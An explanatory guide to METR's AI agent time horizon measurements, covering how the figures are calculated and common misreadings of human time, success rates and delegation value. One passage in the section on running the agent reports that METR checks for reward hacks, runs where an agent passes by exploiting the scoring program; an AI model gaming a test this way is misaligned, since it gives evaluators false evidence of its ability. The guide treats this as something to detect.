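# How to Read AI Agent Time Horizon Figures, and How They Are Commonly Misread

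## What a time horizon figure measures and how it is calculated

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI agent can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person needs for the same task. An AI agent is a language model combined with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, such as a command line, and runs it step by step. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and publishes the best-known figures. In August 2025, for example, it reported a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month.

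METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation lists its measurements, defines a time horizon as the human completion time of tasks on which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate. Human completion time is how long skilled people took on a task or, where METR has no usable timing, an estimate of how long they would take. GPT-5's figure means that if a software task takes a skilled person who is new to the project 2 hours 17 minutes, METR expects a GPT-5 agent to complete it about half the time. The agent is more likely to succeed on shorter tasks and less likely to succeed on longer ones. METR uses the person's time to grade the task's difficulty, so the figure gives little indication of how long the agent would take.

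GPT-5 has fallen from first of 136 tracked models at its release to 71st of 242, according to *GPT-5*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's model index. The GPT-5 figure still shows how the calculation works, because METR used the same method in 2026 to measure stronger models on a larger set of tasks.

### Why METR counts in human time

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) prioritizes evaluations relevant to the risks of AI systems acting autonomously. AI models are usually tested on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, and given a percentage score. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems with this method. Strong models reach near-top scores on new benchmarks faster and faster, and no common scale connects one benchmark to another. A test that is hard enough for a current model is useless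 for an old one. In METR's own collection, GPT-3 (2020) scored zero on the longer tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) scored 100% on the shortest ones.

Measuring task length in human time puts all of these models on one scale. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researcher Richard Ngo had suggested part of this idea in 2023, when he proposed describing general AI by the length of the tasks at which it outperforms human experts, and METR contributed the measurements.

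The other attraction is that people already have a feel for hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, calls human time the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But this familiarity can also make readers overconfident. Someone who has never heard of METR still feels sure of what "two hours" means, but would not feel sure of what "61% on HCAST" means.

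### The tasks

A horizon starts with a task suite, the fixed set of test tasks from which METR calculates it. GPT-5's figure comes from the suite of March 2025, TH1.0, which METR has since replaced twice. It held 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST supplied 97 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with human completion times from about a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, called SWAA, specifically to have something short enough for models like GPT-2; people finish them in 30 seconds or less. Kwa and colleagues give these examples of the range:

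| Task | Human completion time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Rewrite part of a trading simulator for a graphics chip, aiming for a thirtyfold speed-up | 8 hours |

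Every task comes with written instructions, any files the solver needs, and a program that scores the result. Some tasks are closely related, such as making a small crossword and making a larger one, and an agent that can do one can probably do the other. METR groups related tasks into families and gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√*n*, so a task in a family of four counts half as much as a task unrelated to any other.

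### How METR obtains the human times

METR pays people, called baseliners, to attempt the tasks. They are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. On the HCAST tasks, they worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. For the 2025 paper, METR collected over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

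People can take very different times to finish the same task, so METR combines the successful times into one number per task by taking their geometric mean. For three people, this is the cube root of their times multiplied together. If they take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes because the slowest time raises it. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because human times tend to have a long tail of slow finishers, and because it predicted the success of AI models better. Thomas Kwa wrote in a January 2026 METR note that ordinary averages would have come out about 25% higher.

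A more contentious choice is to leave out failed human attempts. Only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, so this removes almost half the evidence. METR excludes the failures because people often failed for reasons that have no equivalent in a model. Some lacked the right expertise, and others got bored or quit early because METR's pay scheme made it more profitable to move on to another task. But if someone abandons a task after three hours that would have taken six, the six hours never enter the average, so the task looks shorter than it is and agents' horizons come out shorter too. METR acknowledges this bias. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that counting the failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. An increase of that size would move GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours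 17 minutes to roughly three hours.

Some tasks have no human timing of this kind. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR's researchers estimated the time from trial runs during quality checks and the times for similar tasks. The RE-Bench tasks count as eight hours because METR gave people eight hours and asked them to get as far as they could. For the SWAA tasks, METR timed its own employees. Estimates are more common among the longest tasks, as Cotra notes, and those tasks matter most for the strongest models.

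METR also calculated a time horizon for its human baseliners, as if they were an AI agent. Their 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because of the pay scheme. Still, it shows that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent performs like a person who has two hours. The human times record how long successful baseliners took, and many baseliners did not succeed.

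### Running the agent

The agent then attempts the same tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the baseliners. It attempts each task several times because it can succeed on one run and fail on another. METR made about eight runs per task for the 2025 paper and now makes six, or around 1,000 runs for a full evaluation.

METR scores each run as a success or a failure. If the scoring program gives a grade on a sliding scale, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR also looks for reward hacks, which are runs where the agent got a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. Software and human reviewers flag suspect runs, and METR rescores them where necessary. According to METR, the process usually takes at least one to two weeks per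 model.

### Fitting the curve

At this stage METR has, for every task, a human completion time and a record of successes and failures. Agents succeed on most of the short tasks and fail on most of the long ones, with a wide band of mixed results between. METR draws a smooth curve through these results, using a standard technique called logistic regression:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete a task, and *p(t)* is the predicted probability that the agent completes a task of that length. The agent's 50% horizon is *h*, and *b* is the steepness of the curve, meaning how fast the agent's chances fall as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the values of *h* and *b* that make the observed successes and failures most probable, taking the family weights into account.

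The formula makes *h* the 50% horizon. When a task takes people exactly *h*, *t/h* is 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so the probability is 1/(1 + 1), or one half.

For a hypothetical agent with *h* = 2 hours and *b* = 1, a task that takes people 30 minutes has a *t/h* of 0.25, so the predicted success rate is 1/1.25, or 80%. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes. For an eight-hour task, *t/h* is 4 and the predicted success rate is 1/5, or 20%. An agent with the same *h* but *b* = 2 has a steeper curve. Its predicted success rate is 94% on 30-minute tasks and 6% on eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is one hour. Both agents have a two-hour time horizon, but they would be quite different to work with.

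The 80% horizon equals *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *b* between roughly 0.8 and 1. Real agents have therefore looked more like the first invented agent than the second. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, *h* and *b*, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. Kwa points out in a note for METR that an agent that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes on those tasks flatten the whole curve.

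The formula depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*, so it assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute task to a 30-minute task, for example, is assumed to add as much difficulty for an agent as going from 30 minutes to five hours, since both are tenfold increases. This works as a first approximation. Across the TH1.0 suite, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in average success rates.

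Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's assumption by fitting a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, which means a task that takes people 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI system than one that takes them five. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to five hours. The assumption held up fairly well outside the flat range, including at GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

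Fithian's result also explains why METR predicts success rates instead of counting successes. The suite does not need to contain a task of exactly 2 hours 17 minutes. The figure is the point where a curve fitted to all the results crosses 50%, so its quality depends on the tasks, the human times and the shape of the curve.

### Misreading is common

In its answers to frequent questions on its measurements page, METR says that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. It also says that a two-hour horizon does not cover all the intellectual work a person can do in two hours, and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs.

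In a METR note of January 2026, Kwa wrote that people often overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support. The misreadings Kwa lists include reading the figure as how long an agent runs, applying it to fields other than software, and assuming that people can hand an agent every task shorter than its horizon. Kwa still argues that horizons show the rate of improvement on software and research tasks even though each figure is rough, because they span several orders of magnitude, from seconds to hours, and that the slope of the trend was always the more important result.

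In February 2026, MIT Technology Review called METR's chart, which plots each model's horizon against its release date, "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Two months later, The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) repeated the phrase and described how people were interpreting the chart. Enthusiasts took it as a sign that machines would soon be able to do most human work, and people worried about AI safety took it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. Some chief executives changed their companies' strategies in response. The chart does not measure job losses or the likelihood of an AI takeover. Sydney Von Arx of METR told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph". The journalist Derek Thompson quotes her remark in an essay on the main ways the chart is misunderstood.

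On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a new suite that includes much longer tasks. MIT Technology Review covered the release and said that readers had often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures are complex, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). All of this evidence comes from METR's staff and journalists, none of whom counted how many readers misread the figures, but the same few mistakes come up each time.

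### Seven checks

A reader can catch those mistakes by putting seven questions to a figure, in this order:

1. Whose hours are they? In METR's figures they belong to skilled people who are new to the project, and an agent's running time is a different quantity.
2. At what success rate? Headlines usually give the 50% horizon, often without the "50%".
3. In what kind of work? METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
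4. Was it a test or a job? A program can score a test task. Much paid work has no such program, and involves other people besides.
5. Which suite did the figure come from? METR has used three, TH1.0, TH1.1 and TH2, and other organisations use the word "horizon" for measures of their own.
6. How precise is it? METR publishes a confidence interval with each figure, the range of values that the data and the method leave plausible, and news reports tend to drop it.
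7. If someone is quoting a trend, which models and which years does it cover? Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end.

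## Whose hours are counted: human working time, not the agent's running time

In December 2025 METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and one headline about the model read "Five hours of expert level autonomy". The five hours are human working time, though the headline sounds as if the model can work on its own for that long. METR expects Claude Opus 4.5 to succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled newcomer to the project nearly five hours, however long the model itself takes.

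A time horizon counts only human completion time. This is easy to confuse with the agent's running time, which is the clock time it spends on the task, and with its unattended time, which is how long it works before a person steps in.

Suppose a programmer gives an agent a bug that would take a skilled newcomer four hours to fix. The agent starts at 10:00, stops at 10:20 to ask which version of a library it should support, gets an answer at once, and finishes at 10:50. The human completion time is four hours, the agent's running time is 50 minutes, and its longest stretch without human input is 30 minutes. The bug would still be a four-hour task if the agent had taken the whole day.

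Plenty of writing about METR's chart confuses human working time with the agent's running time. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* describes METR as asking "How long can the model keep working on its own?" The title of an April 2026 forecast, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026), makes the same mistake, but its opening paragraph explains that a 12-hour horizon means a model can solve problems that take a person about 12 hours, and that the model does not run for 12 hours.

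Careful writers make clear that a task's length is measured in human working time. The headline of a November 2026 article, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), does this, and the article reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. OpenAI also referred to human time when it announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the term as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is not a time horizon because it has no success rate, but it does make clear that the days are human working time.

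### How fast agents work

METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Much of the difference comes from agents taking fewer actions. An agent can often write a piece of code in one go, where a person would write some, run it and revise it, and the agent has less to look up. Many agents also produce code faster than people do. METR gives no exact multiple, but at four times human speed, for example, an agent would finish a task that takes a person 4 hours 49 minutes in about an hour and a quarter.

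"Several times faster" applies only to successful runs. An agent that fails may stop early with a bad answer or keep running until it reaches METR's limit for each run. Estimates of how long an agent will occupy a computer should therefore include failed runs.

METR doesn't publish exact running times because they vary greatly with the company hosting the model and the way the agent is set up. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's agents, a setting called Fast Mode makes Claude Opus 4.6 produce output 2.5 times faster. A run that normally spends 50 minutes producing output would spend 20 minutes on it in Fast Mode, but the model could still do tasks of the same difficulty, so its horizon would stay the same.

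METR says that all the runs of a full evaluation should in theory take about a day, but in practice something often breaks and it has to restart some of them. If the whole batch can finish in a day, no single run takes much longer than that, though some of the tasks take people eight hours or more.

### Developers' claims of 24 and 30 hours

AI companies often advertise how long their agents have run. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025 and wrote in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* that it had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours" on complex, multi-step tasks. Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) added that the model had built an entire software application in that time with minimal oversight, and that the earlier Claude Opus 4 had worked for only seven hours. METR added Sonnet 4.5 to its list the day after its release, with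 a 50% horizon of about two hours.

OpenAI made a similar claim that November, reporting that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests. METR's estimate for that model was under three hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4 was about 80 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a forum user's running log of METR results.

| Model | Long run reported by its developer | METR's 50% horizon |
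|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 7 hours | about 80 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | more than 30 hours | about 2 hours |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | more than 24 hours | under 3 hours |

Reported run length and time horizon don't move together. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the reported run grew more than fourfold, while the horizon grew by roughly half. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a shorter reported run than Sonnet 4.5 but a slightly longer horizon.

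News reports also broadened Anthropic's claim. Anthropic had described something it had observed, but Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* (2025) presented it as a general ability. Tom's Guide's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 can code for 30 hours straight* called the run "nearly a full work week of nonstop AI effort", which reverses the headline mistake by treating the agent's running time as human working time. Thirty hours of running could produce far more than a week of human work, because agents are fast, or much less, if the agent spent most of the time on fixes that didn't work.

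Edwards (2025), in *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours*, noted that the company gave no specific details about the tasks, so outside readers could not tell how difficult they were. To judge that, they would need to know how long a skilled person would take to do the same work, how many times Anthropic tried it, and how many attempts produced a working result.

The number of attempts matters because an agent with a two-hour horizon can occasionally complete a task that takes people much longer. For a horizon of two hours and a steepness of 1, METR's formula predicts a success rate of 1/9, or about 11%, on a task that takes people 16 hours. A company that tried ten such tasks could expect about one success, and would announce that one. So Anthropic's 30 hours and METR's two hours can both be accurate.

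The long runs are still a sign of progress. Edwards pointed out that earlier agents tended to lose coherence over long periods, and a model that stays on one project for 30 hours has improved in that respect.

### Why a long run does not show a long horizon

An agent can keep running for hours without doing anything difficult. It may retry a fix that cannot work, or wait for slow software to finish. Anthropic found that "slow, hanging, or excessive" behaviour accounted for 17% of the times people interrupted its coding agent, Claude Code.

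An agent can run for a long time by repeating a short task. METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Suppose an agent solves the problems one after another, taking three minutes on each. It would run for 50 hours, while a person would need 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. An advertisement could truthfully mention one hour, 50 hours or 1,000 hours, but the job is evidence about a one-hour task.

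METR's reason is that the work is easy to split. A thousand people could take one problem each and finish within the hour, without needing to know what the others were doing. METR applies the same reasoning to searching a text of 10 million words for particular facts. Its example of a real multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. In the January 2026 METR note, Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor", meaning work that has to happen in sequence, that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

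The distinction matters because mistakes do more damage in a sequence. An agent that gets 90% of one-hour problems right will solve about 900 of 1,000 separate problems. But if a job has ten one-hour steps, each dependent on the one before, the agent's chance of finishing without an error is 0.9^10, or about 35%. This calculation underestimates real agents, which can notice and correct errors. But that ability is a large part of what a long task tests, and separate problems hardly test it.

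Most real projects fall somewhere between the two. An agent building an application can write the login page and the search function separately, but the two have to work together at the end. METR's rule excludes work that people can "trivially" split, but offers no way to score a project that can only partly be split. This is another reason the 30-hour claim is hard to interpret. The application may have been one very long task, or a few dozen short ones with some assembly.

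### How long agents run in everyday use

Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, measured how long Claude Code runs unattended. It timed each "turn" from when Claude starts working to when it stops, whether because it has finished, it has a question or the user has interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

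Anthropic compares METR's time horizon estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 with the 99.9th percentile of about 42 minutes in Claude Code, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. METR's tests involve no human interaction and no real-world consequences, while in Claude Code users interrupt and the agent pauses to ask for feedback.

The gap between five hours and 42 minutes is smaller than it looks, because the first figure counts human time and the second counts the agent's. An agent that works six times faster than a person needs about 48 minutes for a task that takes a person 4 hours 49 minutes. Six is only one reading of METR's "several times", but at that speed one of the longest turns in Claude Code could contain a task close to Opus 4.5's horizon. Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them. That may well be true, but the difference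 between these two numbers is weak evidence for it.

The study covers one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software, and the turn lengths come from interactive sessions. A run that a company starts from a script and leaves overnight would not show up. The data end in early 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which also draws on Claude Code data, defines a turn as a run of consecutive interactions between one human input and the next. It deliberately leaves autonomy undefined and instead sets a threshold for turn length and human involvement. So even people who measure unattended time have no agreed unit for it, and "hours of autonomy" figures from different companies may not measure the same thing.

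Many of the pauses Anthropic recorded had little to do with how hard the work was. When Claude stopped on its own, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). In another 13% it needed to clarify a vague request, and in 12% it lacked a password or other access that a more capable model would also need. When people interrupted, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Few of these pauses would arise on METR's self-contained test tasks.

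How long an agent can work unattended also depends on product settings. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, so the user has to stay nearby whatever the agent's time horizon. New users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

### Whether a longer horizon lets people leave an agent for longer

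People who treat the horizon as a measure of autonomy have an argument for doing so. Long tasks usually involve more steps in a row, and a model that can complete more of them before it needs help can also work longer before anyone has to check on it. On this view, a longer horizon should lead to longer useful runs, even though the horizon measures human working time and not the agent's running time.

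Some of Anthropic's data support this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest category of tasks doubled among Anthropic's staff, while the average number of times people stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. METR's time horizon estimates for leading models also roughly doubled over about the same period, from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5.

Among Claude Code's users as a whole, the length of the longest turns did not closely follow model releases. The longest turns lengthened smoothly, whereas they should have jumped with each release if better models were the only cause. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work, and that the product itself was improving. From mid-January the longest turns got shorter, even though Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and METR measured a much longer horizon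 for it (about 12 hours, according to Donahue). Anthropic's best guesses are that the number of users had doubled, which changed the mix of people and projects, and that people had come back from their holidays to more narrowly defined work.

A better model may also finish the same work in less time, and one that hands parts of a job to subagents working in parallel gets through more in each hour. A developer could therefore lengthen an agent's time horizon and shorten its running time in the same release.

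With the same product and the same kind of work, a user can therefore reasonably expect to leave a model with a much longer horizon alone for longer. But if someone comfortably leaves an agent alone for an hour today, a doubling of the horizon doesn't mean that two hours will be fine. Less frequent supervision also saves less effort than it seems to. Kwa points out that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more human work. Kwa says researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the results to work out the time saved.

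The kind of work matters even more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use agents. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam converted scores on another index into horizons rather than using METR measurements. Even if the true gap is much smaller, a manager deciding how long to leave an agent alone will learn more from timing it on the team's own work than from METR's chart.

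## What the success rate promises, and when a task can be delegated

METR expects an agent to fail about as often as it succeeds on tasks as long as its 50% time horizon. News reports often misread this as reliable performance. *The Graph That Broke the Internet*, an article on the AI news site Creati.ai, says that a model with a 30-minute horizon "can reliably complete" 30-minute tasks "with a 50% success rate". It later says that GPT-5 reliably handles tasks of one to two hours. METR's figures imply that GPT-5 succeeds on about 66% of its attempts at one-hour tasks and 53% at two-hour tasks, so between a third and a half of those attempts would fail.

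In its report on an early METR result, Glitchwire said top models could "reliably complete" tasks that take a skilled person 50 to 60 minutes. But METR had warned in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that introduced the measure, that models could not reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance.

Other reports leave out the success rate, as Faisal's article does when it reports that leading models can now complete week-long tasks. A reader will probably take "can complete" to mean "will usually complete". Cotra avoided this misreading by writing that Claude Opus 4.5 "could succeed around half the time" at software tasks that would take a human engineer about five hours.

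### GPT-5's success rate at other task lengths

METR published two horizons for GPT-5, which tdko logged at the time as 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points are enough to calculate a predicted success rate for a task of any length. An 80% success rate means four successes for every failure, so in METR's formula (137/25)^*b* has to equal 4, which makes the steepness *b* about 0.81.

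| Human completion time | Predicted success rate for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| just under 4 minutes | 95% |
| 9 minutes | 90% |
| 25 minutes | 80% (published by METR) |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% (published by METR) |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at the horizon. GPT-5 would complete about one in four eight-hour tasks, although they are more than three times as long as its horizon. It would also fail a third of one-hour tasks, which are less than half as long as its horizon. The claim that GPT-5 can do tasks of up to two hours is therefore wrong about both shorter and longer tasks.

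The 90% and 95% rows are extrapolations. METR publishes no horizon above 80% and does not endorse extending its curve that far. The table's three shortest lengths also lie between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian's curve was nearly flat, so the 80% point or the 95% point could have moved a long way if a few results had been different.

The table describes a model from August 2025, and newer models have much longer horizons. The calculation works for any model with published 50% and 80% horizons.

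*The Graph That Broke the Internet* also argues that a time horizon hides how errors build up over a long task. But METR scores the finished task, so uncorrected errors already lower an agent's success rate on long tasks.

### Why a two-hour task is not a coin toss

In its report on GPT-5, METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the report's "50% chance" does not mean that every task of about horizon length is a coin toss. If it were, six runs would all have the same result on only one task in 32.

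Fithian found the same tendency across METR's whole January 2026 suite. In 83% of cases, an agent's runs on a given task either all succeeded or all failed. If an agent's chances depended only on a task's length, this would happen in about 60% of cases. Even that share is high because many tasks are much too easy or much too hard for a given agent.

Human completion time is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model. An hour of tedious data entry and an hour of work that depends on strategic insight count as equally long, but *The Graph That Broke the Internet* notes that models often do well at the first and struggle with the second.

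"Every time" here means in all of METR's runs, and METR runs each task only about six to eight times. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten on a task has a 53% chance of passing six runs out of six. GPT-5 therefore probably fails occasionally on some of the tasks it "always" completes, and a company that plans to run one of them a thousand times should expect some failures.

The split makes a first attempt much more informative than it would be if every task were a coin toss. Suppose that a third of two-hour tasks always succeed, a third always fail, and the agent has even odds on the remaining third. Half of all first attempts succeed, and two attempts in a row succeed on 5/12 of tasks, which is all of the first third plus a quarter of the varying third. An agent that succeeds on its first attempt at a task therefore has a five-in-six chance of succeeding on the second, compared with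 one in six if the first attempt fails.

Someone who gives an agent the same kind of job every week will soon learn whether the agent can do it. So the 50% figure is most useful before the first attempt, when the user knows only the task's length.

### Trying a failed task again

Agents are cheap to run compared with people, so an obvious response to a 50% success rate is to run the agent several times. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in three would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%.

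Under the one-third split, three attempts produce at least one success on only about 63% of tasks. The tasks that always succeed make up one third of all tasks. The varying third adds about 29 percentage points, because three attempts at even odds produce at least one success 88% of the time. Ten attempts would bring the total to almost 67%, and it can never go higher, because the agent always fails the remaining third.

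Reaching 63% requires a way to tell which attempt succeeded. If a program tests the result, as on METR's tasks, the user can run the agent three times and keep the version that passes. Without such a test, a person has to check up to three results, and someone who cannot judge them and picks one at random still has only a 50% success rate. Taking the majority answer does not help either, because it is right only half the time on the varying third of tasks and never on the hopeless third.

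Retries help more when the user changes something between attempts, such as by adding missing information to the instructions. METR's runs start from the same instructions each time, so the split does not measure how much such changes would help.

### When delegating saves time

A 50% success rate can still be useful, even though Kwa warns in METR's January 2026 note against delegating every task shorter than the horizon. Whether a task is worth delegating depends largely on how long the result takes to check and on what happens to the errors.

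Suppose a programmer has a task that would take 120 minutes by hand. An agent has a 50% chance of completing it, and checking the agent's work takes *r* minutes. If the work is good, the programmer has spent *r* minutes. If it is bad, the programmer has spent *r* minutes and then does the task by hand, which takes another 120. The average cost is

*r* + 0.5 × 120 = *r* + 60 minutes.

The programmer's average time is less than 120 minutes whenever *r* is under 60. With a 15-minute check, delegating would save the programmer 45 minutes on average, even though the agent fails half the time.

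Delegating generally saves time if checking the result takes less time than the success rate multiplied by the time the task would take by hand. Even a very low success rate saves time if the check is quick enough. An agent with a 10% chance of completing the 120-minute task saves 11 minutes on average if an automatic test can check the result in one minute.

The rule also means that a task well beyond an agent's horizon can be better to delegate than one well within it. At the success rates in the table, GPT-5 saves time on a 25-minute task if the check takes less than 20 minutes, and on an eight-hour task if it takes less than about two hours. The long task fails much more often, but each success saves a day's work. The advantage disappears if checking the long task takes most of a morning, as it may well when the work is complicated.

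The example is simplified in ways that mostly favour the agent. The programmer should count the time spent writing instructions as part of *r*. The 120 minutes should also be the time the programmer would need to do the task. Someone who knows the project well might need only an hour for a task that takes METR's newcomers two, and the check would then have to take less than 30 minutes. The example also treats a failed attempt as worthless, which works against the agent, because a programmer can sometimes finish a failed attempt in less time than it would take to start again.

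With the one-third split, an agent that fails its first attempt has a one-in-six chance of succeeding on the second, so another try is worthwhile only if checking it takes less than 20 minutes. A programmer who thought of the task as a coin toss would accept a check of up to an hour, and would lose time on average whenever it took more than 20 minutes.

### When 80% is too low

All of this assumes that the programmer catches every failure. If an agent completes 120-minute tasks with an 80% success rate and nobody checks the results, each delegated task saves 120 minutes, but one in five is wrong. If a wrong result takes more than ten hours to fix later, delegating loses time, because a fifth of ten hours is 120 minutes. An unnoticed error in a script that moves customer records to a new database could easily take longer than that to fix.

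With a 98% success rate, the same programmer would save time on average unless an error set them back more than 100 hours. Kwa similarly writes that some tasks need a success probability of 98% or more before they are worth automating. These are tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify.

In practice, most checks catch only some errors. If the programmer spends 15 minutes checking each of the 80% agent's results and catches three failures in four, they redo 15% of the tasks, and 5% of the results still go out wrong. Checking and redoing take an average of 33 minutes per task. Delegation then saves time overall unless an undetected error wastes more than 29 hours on average. Without any checking, the agent would need a success rate of about 93% to reach the same 29-hour threshold.

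An agent that succeeds 50% of the time and makes obvious mistakes can be more useful than one that succeeds 80% of the time and makes hidden ones. A time horizon doesn't measure how easy an agent's mistakes are to spot. METR's scoring programs find nearly all of them automatically, but users have to find out separately how easy they are to spot in other work.

### The 80% horizon

Readers who want more dependable work will look for the 80% horizon, which METR publishes for each model. But METR calculates it from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, and Kwa calls it "kind of an afterthought/robustness check".

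Suppose a developer improves GPT-5 only on long tasks, and the new fitted curve has a 50% horizon of four hours and a steepness of 0.6. Because the curve is flatter, the 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes, slightly shorter than the original 25, even though the model has not become worse at any task. A reader who saw only the 80% figures would conclude that the upgrade had not improved the model.

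The choice of success rate can also change which model is ahead. According to tdko's log, just before GPT-5's release, xAI's Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, but o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes.

Kwa recommends a more flexible curve to anyone who wants to measure high success rates and has a large enough benchmark. METR used a simpler curve because it had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters and wanted a method that was easy to understand.

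### Why there is no 99% horizon

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, although it is the figure many businesses most want. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, but METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks in total.

An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 different tasks without a failure (0.99^300). An agent therefore needs a perfect record on at least about 300 tasks before we can say, with the usual 95% confidence, that it fails no more than 1% of the time.

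METR could not compensate for a smaller set of tasks by running each one more often. An agent's runs on the same task mostly have the same result, so a tenth success on one task adds very little evidence about any other. The tasks also have to be realistic and varied, or the suite might not include the kind of task the agent would fail in actual use.

Measuring a 99% horizon would also require very short tasks, since agents come close to 99% only on those. Extending GPT-5's curve that far, which METR does not endorse, gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds. METR says very short tasks are harder to design and to time reliably with people. As agents improve, the relevant tasks get longer and cost more to time. Fithian reports that about four people typically attempted each task. At that rate, 300 two-hour tasks would require 2,400 hours of human work, nearly as much as METR collected for its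 entire 2025 paper.

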